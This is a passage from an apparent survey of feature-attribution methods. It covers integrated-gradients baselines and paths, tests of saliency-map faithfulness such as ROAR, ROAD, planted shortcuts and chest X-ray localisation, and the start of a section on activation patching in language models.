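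Sarpong and Commey defend a general version of this view in their 2026 survey. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, such as the baseline and the path, and that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is incorrect because integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

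The defence answers the charge that the scores are miscalculated, but users can still be misled if they read the scores as answers to local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. With several features, the scores do not give the effect of removing just one. The table compares three quantities, with all baselines at zero. "Effect of removal" is how much the output falls when only the listed feature is reset to zero.

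| Function and input | Feature | Slope | Integrated gradients | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x² − x at 1 | x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With one feature, integrated gradients equals the effect of removing that feature. In the last row, it gives x₂ a score of zero even though removing x₂ reduces the output from 1 to 0. This happens because all features move away from the baseline together, and x₁ is smaller than x₂ throughout. The score therefore describes the effect of changing all features gradually and together, which may not be the change the user has in mind.

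The axioms also leave out much of what faithfulness requires. They hold for every function the formula applies to, including a network with random weights, whose integrated gradients maps can still show the outline of the photograph. Under implementation invariance, two networks that compute the same function by different steps receive the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

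## How much does integrated gradients depend on its baseline?

The axioms behind integrated gradients hold for any baseline, so they cannot help a user choose one. Yet the choice can change every score. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 2), where the output is 2. From a baseline (a, b), the scores are

IG₁ = (1 − a)(2 + b)/2 and IG₂ = (2 − b)(1 + a)/2.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
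|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The scores in every row add up to 2, so completeness can't be used to choose between the baselines. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change, so its score is zero. With (2, 0), x₁ falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the product, so its score is negative. Requiring a baseline with an output of zero would not help either, because all three meet that requirement.

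### What the usual baselines hide

A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, as it did on MNIST. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts receive no credit. Likewise, a baseline of white or any other uniform colour gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour.

The problem also affects data other than images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that uses a patient's blood sugar level. If the baseline uses zero to represent a missing value, integrated gradients gives blood sugar a score of zero for a patient whose level is zero, although that level would be fatal.

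The "maximum distance" baseline sets each colour value to whichever end of the permitted range is further away, so no pixel equals its baseline and no colour is hidden. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph and still contains much of its content, so it represents missing information poorly.

Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline seems closer to what people mean by missing information. But blurring hardly changes pixels in the middle of a large, evenly coloured area, so they receive little attribution and the map emphasises edges and texture.

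A baseline of random noise doesn't hide any one colour, but some of its pixels will be close to the original values by chance, and those pixels lose their credit. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes these accidental gaps. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried using the photograph itself with Gaussian noise added as the baseline. In a linear model, each pixel's score then averages to zero because the noise does, so in a nonlinear model the average signed score reflects only the model's curvature.

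The average of all training images is another possible baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that for ImageNet this average is a nearly uniform grey, so grey pixels get little attribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average can also be a state that never occurs. It tested integrated gradients on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection, with the mean state as the baseline. All the variables scored low near the centre of the system's trajectories, as expected when the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

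### Expected gradients

Instead of averaging the training images, expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, averages the scores obtained from many of them:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))].

The expectation is over training images x′ and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, a program averages the results over a few hundred random pairs of x′ and α.

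Suppose a model computes x₁x₂ and has two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2). For the input (1, 2), integrated gradients gives scores of (0, 2) with the first example as the baseline and (2, 0) with the second. Expected gradients averages these scores to get (1, 1), while using the mean of the two examples, (0.5, 1), as a single baseline gives (0.75, 0.75). The expected gradients scores add up to the model's output, 2, minus its average output over the training examples, 0. With the mean example as the baseline, the scores add up to 1.5, because the output at that baseline is 0.5.

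Expected gradients has no single blind colour, since the training images contain many colours at each position. It needs more samples than integrated gradients for the scores to add up correctly. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports that it can also favour irrelevant background. This is probably because the backgrounds of other photographs rarely match the one being explained, so xᵢ − xᵢ′ is seldom close to zero there.

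Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly. They replaced the pixels with the highest attributions with average or blurred values and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were replaced with blurred values.

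They then replaced a whole box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because most of the objects were near the centre of the image. The researchers published curves rather than summary scores and did not name a best baseline.

The result for blurring suggests a problem with the test. The test has to replace each removed pixel with some value, which is itself a kind of baseline, and a map may score well because its own baseline matches that replacement. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether a uniform noise baseline would score even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

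### The choice of path

Even with a fixed baseline, the path can change the scores, as in the earlier example of the curved path for x₁x₂. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), raising x₁ before x₂ gives scores of (0, 2), while raising x₂ first gives (2, 0).

The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed copies of the photograph. In expected gradients, the line runs between two photographs, and the images along it look like double exposures. Few real photographs resemble either kind of image, so training does little to control the network's gradients there. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that the output for the correct class rises quickly near the black image and then levels off. Much of the credit therefore comes from very dark copies. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, add that the later steps contribute mostly noise.

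Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, let the network's gradients determine the path from the baseline to the image. At each step, the method moves only the pixels with the smallest derivatives towards their final values. For a photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. The scores still add up to the change in output, but because the path depends on the model, the scores for the sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores. The method also postpones moving pixels with large derivatives, whether those derivatives come from noise or from a feature the network uses.

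*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) keeps the path close to realistic images like those in the training data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, and follows the shortest curved route through the space of codes. Errors in this second network can affect the map. The researchers also trained their classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the method would be harder to apply to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs than it was in their experiments.

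*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* derives the curved route from the classifier's own gradients, so it needs no autoencoder. But it must search for a route for every image, and the random sampling in that search adds noise.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a singular value decomposition to break the difference between the baseline and the image into components. The method adds the largest components first, since they usually contain the broad structure, and the fine detail last. This took about 16 percent longer than integrating along a straight line from the baseline to the image.

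They compared several paths on ImageNet. For each map, they measured the classifier's confidence as they added pixels to an image in order of their scores, and again as they removed pixels in the same order. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
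| Through the autoencoder's codes | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| From blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| From coarse to fine | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The path through the autoencoder's codes scored almost the same as the straight line, so more realistic intermediate images brought little benefit here. The guided path did better than the straight line on ImageNet, but worse on photographs of pets with two of the three classifiers.

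The blurred-to-sharp path starts from a blurred image, while the others in the table start from a black one, so the comparison mixes the effect of the path with the effect of the baseline. Kim and colleagues separated the two effects for three of the methods, using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18.

| Path | Black baseline | Mean image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
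| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| From coarse to fine | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one almost doubled the straight line's score. The coarse-to-fine path scored more than twice as high as the straight line with the black baseline, but only 0.010 higher with the blurred one. With the mean image as the baseline, the guided path scored highest. Comparing paths from a single baseline can therefore greatly exaggerate how much the path matters. The coarse-to-fine path's score varied least across baselines, which is an advantage for users with no good reason to prefer one. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument for the path does not guarantee a faithful map.

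### Choosing a baseline automatically

If no single baseline suits every image, a program could weight several baselines separately for each image. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compute maps from six baselines: a black image, a white one, two uniform images in colours taken from the photograph, and two images of random noise. For each map, they count how many of the top-ranked pixels they must cover to halve the class score. Maps that require fewer covered pixels get more weight in the final average.

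They compared this with an equal average of the same baselines on seven classifiers. The mean area under the deletion curve (lower is better) fell from 0.0575 to 0.0428, and the maps' overlap with the objects' outlines rose from 0.407 to 0.455, but the calculation took 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

Better deletion scores are weak evidence that the maps became more faithful, because the weights already favour maps that do well when pixels are covered. The overlap measure doesn't have this problem, but a map can score well on it by marking the object even if the network did not use all of the object.

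Other researchers define a neutral baseline by the model's output. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) search for a baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours neither class, so that the sign of a score has a clear meaning. In a model that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, for example, a positive score for hippocampal volume should mean that a larger volume favours the healthy class. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data.

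A decision boundary contains many points, so the method needs a further rule to pick one. If a classifier's boundary were at x₁x₂ = 0, all three baselines in the first table would lie on it, and the score for x₁ could be positive, zero or negative depending on which one is chosen.

*FRInGe* replaces the baseline image with a target prediction in which every class is equally likely. The method starts with the photograph and changes it step by step until the prediction approaches this target, adding up the gradients along the way. Martino and Tschiatschek tested how well the sizes of the attributions matched the changes in the classifier's confidence as they added pixels. On ResNet-18, *FRInGe* scored 0.597 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.443. On Inception-v3, the figures were 0.761 and 0.673.

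The blurred-to-sharp path did better than *FRInGe* in the simpler insertion test, which uses only the ranking of the pixels (0.563 against 0.492 on ResNet-18). The researchers suggest that this path may have benefited because the test also used blurring.

Invisible changes to an image can make a network's prediction undecided even though the object is still there. To discourage such changes, the researchers penalise fine-grained patterns along the path. The final image therefore depends on their settings, and its prediction may not quite reach the target. The scores add up to the difference between the network's prediction for the photograph and its prediction for the image the method actually reached.

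### Baselines for text

For a language model, the baseline must supply a vector for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Common choices are a vector of zeros, the vector of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and the vector of the padding token, which fills unused positions in short texts. Each choice assumes that the model treats the vector as the absence of a word. This is doubtful for padding, because models usually ignore padded positions during training and so may never learn to treat the padding vector as neutral in a position they don't ignore. Points on the line between two token vectors generally don't correspond to any token.

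There is less evidence about baselines and paths for text than for images. In a pilot study on text classification, Kim and colleagues found that their coarse-to-fine path came close to the straight path's results only when its settings made it almost straight. An ordering that suits photographs may therefore not suit sentences. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the result can depend on how the model splits words into tokens and on the rest of the prompt.

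### An arbitrary setting or a necessary contrast?

Critics can argue that integrated gradients is unreliable if changing the baseline, which the network does not determine, can reverse the sign of a score. No experiment has identified a generally correct baseline, so someone who wants a particular map could try several and publish only the most convenient result. Tests of map quality do not settle the choice either, because they also need values to replace the inputs they remove.

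Defenders reply that explaining any difference requires something to compare with. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) compare the baseline to the road against which people measure a car's speed, which has no meaning without a reference. Sarpong and Commey also consider dependence on the baseline correct. They see a failure only when researchers do not state the baseline or present the resulting scores as the only correct ones.

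The defence is convincing when the user has a real comparison in mind. If a doctor wants to know why a model assigns one patient a higher risk than a typical healthy patient, the healthy patient's values are a sensible baseline. With text, comparing "the film was good" with "the film was bad" gives all the credit to the last word, because the other words do not change. This explains why the model scores one sentence higher than the other, but not how it uses the word "film".

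A black image is harder to defend as the default. Cui and Fan argue for it because people and models both understand images through pixel values, for which zero is the implicit reference. But the constant-shift test showed that zero is a convention of the encoding, and Cui and Fan themselves report that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a black image. A black baseline also explains the output by comparing the photograph with a black image, and few people who ask why a network recognised a killer whale want that comparison.

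Choosing a baseline also does not fully specify a question such as "why a cat rather than a dog?", because the baseline is a second input, while the question concerns two classes. The user also needs to explain the difference between the two classes' logits, or choose a baseline that represents the other class. *GANMEX* (2021) does the latter, using a generative network to create the baselines. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that their target prediction could favour a chosen alternative class in the same way, but this would not determine the integration path.

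### What to report

In their checklist for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state the baseline, or the distribution they drew baselines from and the number of samples. They also ask for the path, the number of steps and the output explained. The choice of output can matter as much as the baseline. When Kim and colleagues explained logits instead of probabilities, their method's insertion-minus-deletion score fell by 0.129 on average.

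For images, "zero baseline" is ambiguous. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training data before passing an image to the network, and a zero after that step is grey rather than black. A report should therefore state the baseline's actual colour. It should also give the model's output at the baseline and the sum of the scores, so that readers can check completeness, and mention if the display drops the scores' signs.

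Researchers should also repeat the calculation with at least one other baseline that suits the question, and publish both maps if the conclusion changes. With the three baselines in the first table, this check would support the claim that x₂ contributes positively to the output, but it would not support any claim about the sign of x₁'s contribution.

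## Do saliency maps find the features a model relies on?

A saliency map can change when a network's weights change and still mark parts of an image that the model doesn't rely on. To check for this, researchers remove the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes, or they train a model on data with a planted shortcut so that they know what it relies on. In medicine, they also compare maps with regions that radiologists have outlined, but this tests whether the map agrees with radiologists, not whether it shows what the model relies on.

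### Deletion and insertion curves

The comparisons of baselines and integration paths relied on deletion and insertion curves, which track the probability of a class as a program removes or restores pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the program removes successive quarters of the pixels, the area under the deletion curve is 0.25. If another map's ranking gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the same starting point, the area is 0.55, so the first map did better at finding pixels that affect the output.

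A test that removes pixels has to fill them with grey or some other value, so the network may fail only because the image looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so most of the drop came from the images looking unfamiliar.

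### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the top-ranked pixels were informative, the new network should be less accurate. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

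The table shows the new networks' accuracy in percent after the removal of 90 percent of the pixels. Lower is better for the map.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient, signs kept | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
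| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random ranking here, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better on all three datasets when only 10 percent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse than the plain gradient on Food 101 and Birdsnap. On Food 101, removing the 90 percent of pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 83.14 percent, almost the same as for intact images.

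Part of this failure comes from the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative derivative came last. Squaring the scores first ranks pixels by absolute value, and with this change all three basic methods did slightly better than random. This is the fairer result for the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, because that map also drops the signs.

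SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, which can hide the pixels to which the network is most sensitive. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both give it 9. A pixel with a derivative of 1 in both copies gets 1 from SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, and 0 from VarGrad.

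ROAR also has a basic limitation because it tests a map of one network by training another. If two parts of an image contain the same information and the original network uses only one, a faithful map marks that part. Once that part is removed, the new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone.

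Their own test on artificial data shows a related problem. Only 4 of its 16 features contained information about the label, and the researchers ranked these four last. As they removed the other 12, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone, which they took as evidence that ROAR had detected a bad ranking. But one noise term affected all 16 features, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model could therefore have depended on features that are unimportant by ROAR's measure. ROAR measures the information about the label in the remaining pixels, which can differ from the information the original network used.

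### Clues in the shape of the hole

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), a paper on another saliency method, also objects that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good map causes the program to erase the object. The retrained network can find the grey patch and answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score.

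Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the shape formed by a saliency map's selected pixels reveals about an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that marked those pixels. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for one trained on full images.

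Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third term cancels the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the image, and a uniform grey fill makes it easy.

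Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together. This fill made rankings of eight methods more consistent across two tests. If a map is good, removing its highest-ranked pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and removing its lowest-ranked pixels first should lower it slowly. The rank correlation between the results of these two tests was −0.01 with a uniform fill and retraining, and rose to 0.61 with the new fill.

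The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, since the rankings of methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took less than 1 percent of ROAR's computing time. Some conclusions also changed. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients went from the worst of four related methods to the best.

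ROAD does not remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) tested the effect of blurring saliency maps without using the image or the network. This blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is that a solid hole destroys more information than scattered dots, because the network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained accuracy at 70.99 percent, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it at 28.15 percent. This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tend to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input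 Features with Predictive Information* (2021) offers the same explanation for Grad-CAM's good ROAR result on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method made that method's result similar to Grad-CAM's.

Researchers now often combine several tests. In 2026, Kim and colleagues added ROAD and localisation measures to their insertion and deletion results. Their coarse-to-fine path ranked first under ROAD on all three ImageNet classifiers. Agreement between the tests strengthens their case, but the tests are not fully independent if they all favour smooth maps.

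### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test saliency maps without removing pixels if they control what the model learns. In their 2020 study of model debugging, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97 percent of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background.

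The researchers compared the maps with a mask covering only the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for most of the 15 methods, but below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two that had done best in ROAR. They then adjusted the mask to match each method's map of the background alone, and every method scored at least 0.78. They concluded that the methods could identify this shortcut. However, the second comparison is lenient, because a method that only traces edges would also produce similar maps of a background with and without a bird.

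The maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 percent of the images and compared each image's map with one from a network trained on its correct label. The maps were similar, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. This is understandable, since a network can use the right part of a bird image and still have learned to classify it as a dog.

Their first experiment lacked an important control, a map of the same image from a network that does not rely on the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added this control in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images switched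 more than 85 percent of the predictions to that class. In the control networks, adding it switched less than 10 percent.

The table gives a score for how closely the maps resembled a mask that marks only the hospital tag. The score should be high when the network uses the tag and low when it does not.

| Method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
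|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation was best at marking a tag that the network used, but it also had the highest score in both columns where the network ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, the scores hardly depended on whether the network used the tag, and the plain gradient scored higher when the network ignored it. Without a control, a bright tag on a map is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to mark.

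An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps that the two kinds of network produced for untagged images. For hand X-rays, the SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. Even the lower figures do not mean that the engineer would notice a problem, because retraining with a different random seed can also change a network's maps substantially, and nothing in an untagged image points to the tag.

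*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) suggests that the choice of method matters. In one example, integrated gradients marked both an aeroplane and the blue sky behind it, while a version that squares and averages the scores over noisy copies of the image marked the sky as the important feature.

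### What people did with the maps

A map that marks a shortcut helps only if people act on it, and some do not. Participants in the 2020 study also rated a classifier that relied on backgrounds. With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, their median recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4 for a normal model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants who saw the faulty model's maps said that the maps did not highlight the expected part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because of the predictions, as they had with the classifier whose top layer was random.

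The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The median rating of a model that used a shortcut was 3 in both groups with SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 without any explanation. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 was 2, from participants who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that tests how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag, affects the prediction.

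### Chest X-rays

Many medical studies use saliency maps to show where a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a map scores the diseased pixels above the others. For comparison, they averaged the annotations from all the training and validation images into one map and used it for every patient.

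| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that did significantly better than the average map, but it failed the weight randomization test on both datasets. Guided backpropagation passed only after the researchers had randomized the whole network, including the lower layers. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

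Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven saliency methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined them again as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Its overlap with the first outlines was on average 26.6 percent lower than the second group's, and its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29.4 percent less often than the point a radiologist chose.

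These averages combine very different results. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 percent worse than the radiologists', while for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1 percent better. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The model scored 0.969 out of 1 at separating X-rays with support devices, such as tubes and wires, from those without, but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device only 35.7 percent of the time.

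Saporta and colleagues caution that poor localisation could come from either the saliency method or the model. Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would mark the tube and get a low localisation score, while an unfaithful map could mark the lung and get a high one, hiding the risk that the model will miss untreated patients. Even a model that uses the diseased area may need only part of it, so a faithful map need not cover the whole outline.

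Good localisation is still useful evidence if researchers have independently shown that the model uses the object. Otherwise, it shows only that the map highlights the region a radiologist would mark.

### How the test changes the ranking

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) ran deletion tests on a current model, a breast MRI classifier built on the vision transformer DINOv3, using several ways of removing a patch. One painted the patch black with a value far outside the normal range of the scans, and another filled it with the darkest value in the scan. A third, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch at all and left the other values unchanged.

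They also noted that some methods explain a particular class while others, such as attention maps, do not, so they averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes to make the comparison fair. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | Attention masking | Attention masking, map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
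| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | – | – | 0.407 |

When patches were replaced with black, no method did much better than random, probably because blacking out any patches produced strange images that disrupted the model. When patches were removed by attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (which weights attention by the gradient of the class score) clearly did best. Grad-CAM lost most of this advantage when its maps were averaged over the classes. Much of its success therefore came from computing maps for a specific class.

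The classifier was right only 57 percent of the time, and the test set had 116 scans, so the ranking may not hold for better models. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, but it works only for transformers. A map's appearance is also a poor guide to what the model relies on, since most class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases even though their deletion results differed considerably.

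### Which uses does the evidence support?

Saliency maps have exposed real shortcuts. Grad-CAM suggested that a classifier was using gender to tell doctors from nurses, and Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to discover that a horse classifier relied on a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. In both cases, a person could see that the marked feature was irrelevant to the task, and the researchers then checked their suspicion by changing the data or the image.

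The evidence best supports using saliency maps to suggest or help confirm a shortcut that people can see. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected feature and for the class associated with it. Because maps can falsely suggest that a model relies on a feature, it is worth computing the same maps for a model known to ignore the feature, if one is available. Adding the feature to other images, or removing it, then tests directly whether the model's predictions depend on it.

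The evidence does not support treating a saliency map with no suspicious marks as proof that a model is free of shortcuts. Agreement between benchmarks also does not guarantee that a method will work on a new task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that success on data with a known answer does not necessarily carry over to real data. Comparing several methods may not resolve the uncertainty, because they can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

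When doctors need to know where a disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate it. Its output can be checked against radiologists' outlines, which are the right standard for that task.

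## Why do gradients remain useful inside language models?

Pixel maps are hard to test partly because a pixel's "importance" can mean several things, and researchers rarely say which one a map should measure. People who study language models use gradients for a narrower purpose, which is to estimate quickly how a model's output would change if they replaced one of its internal values with another specific value. They can then check the estimate by making the replacement.

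Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector and pass the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The final total at the last token determines a logit for every possible next token.

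### Replacing one internal value

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Neel Nanda's first prompt, called the clean prompt, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". The second, called the corrupted prompt, has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right answer becomes "John". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

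The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its internal values, called activations. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, but replaces the activation at one chosen place with the saved one and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. If this changes the answer from "John" to "Mary", the saved activation contained enough information to determine the name.

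Nanda patched the residual stream at one layer and one token at a time. In the early layers, the patch restored the clean answer only at the token where the prompts differ. After layers 7 and 8, it did so only at the last token, so those layers move the relevant information from one token to the other.

Every patch requires a new run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching them one by one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts, and a reliable result requires many pairs.

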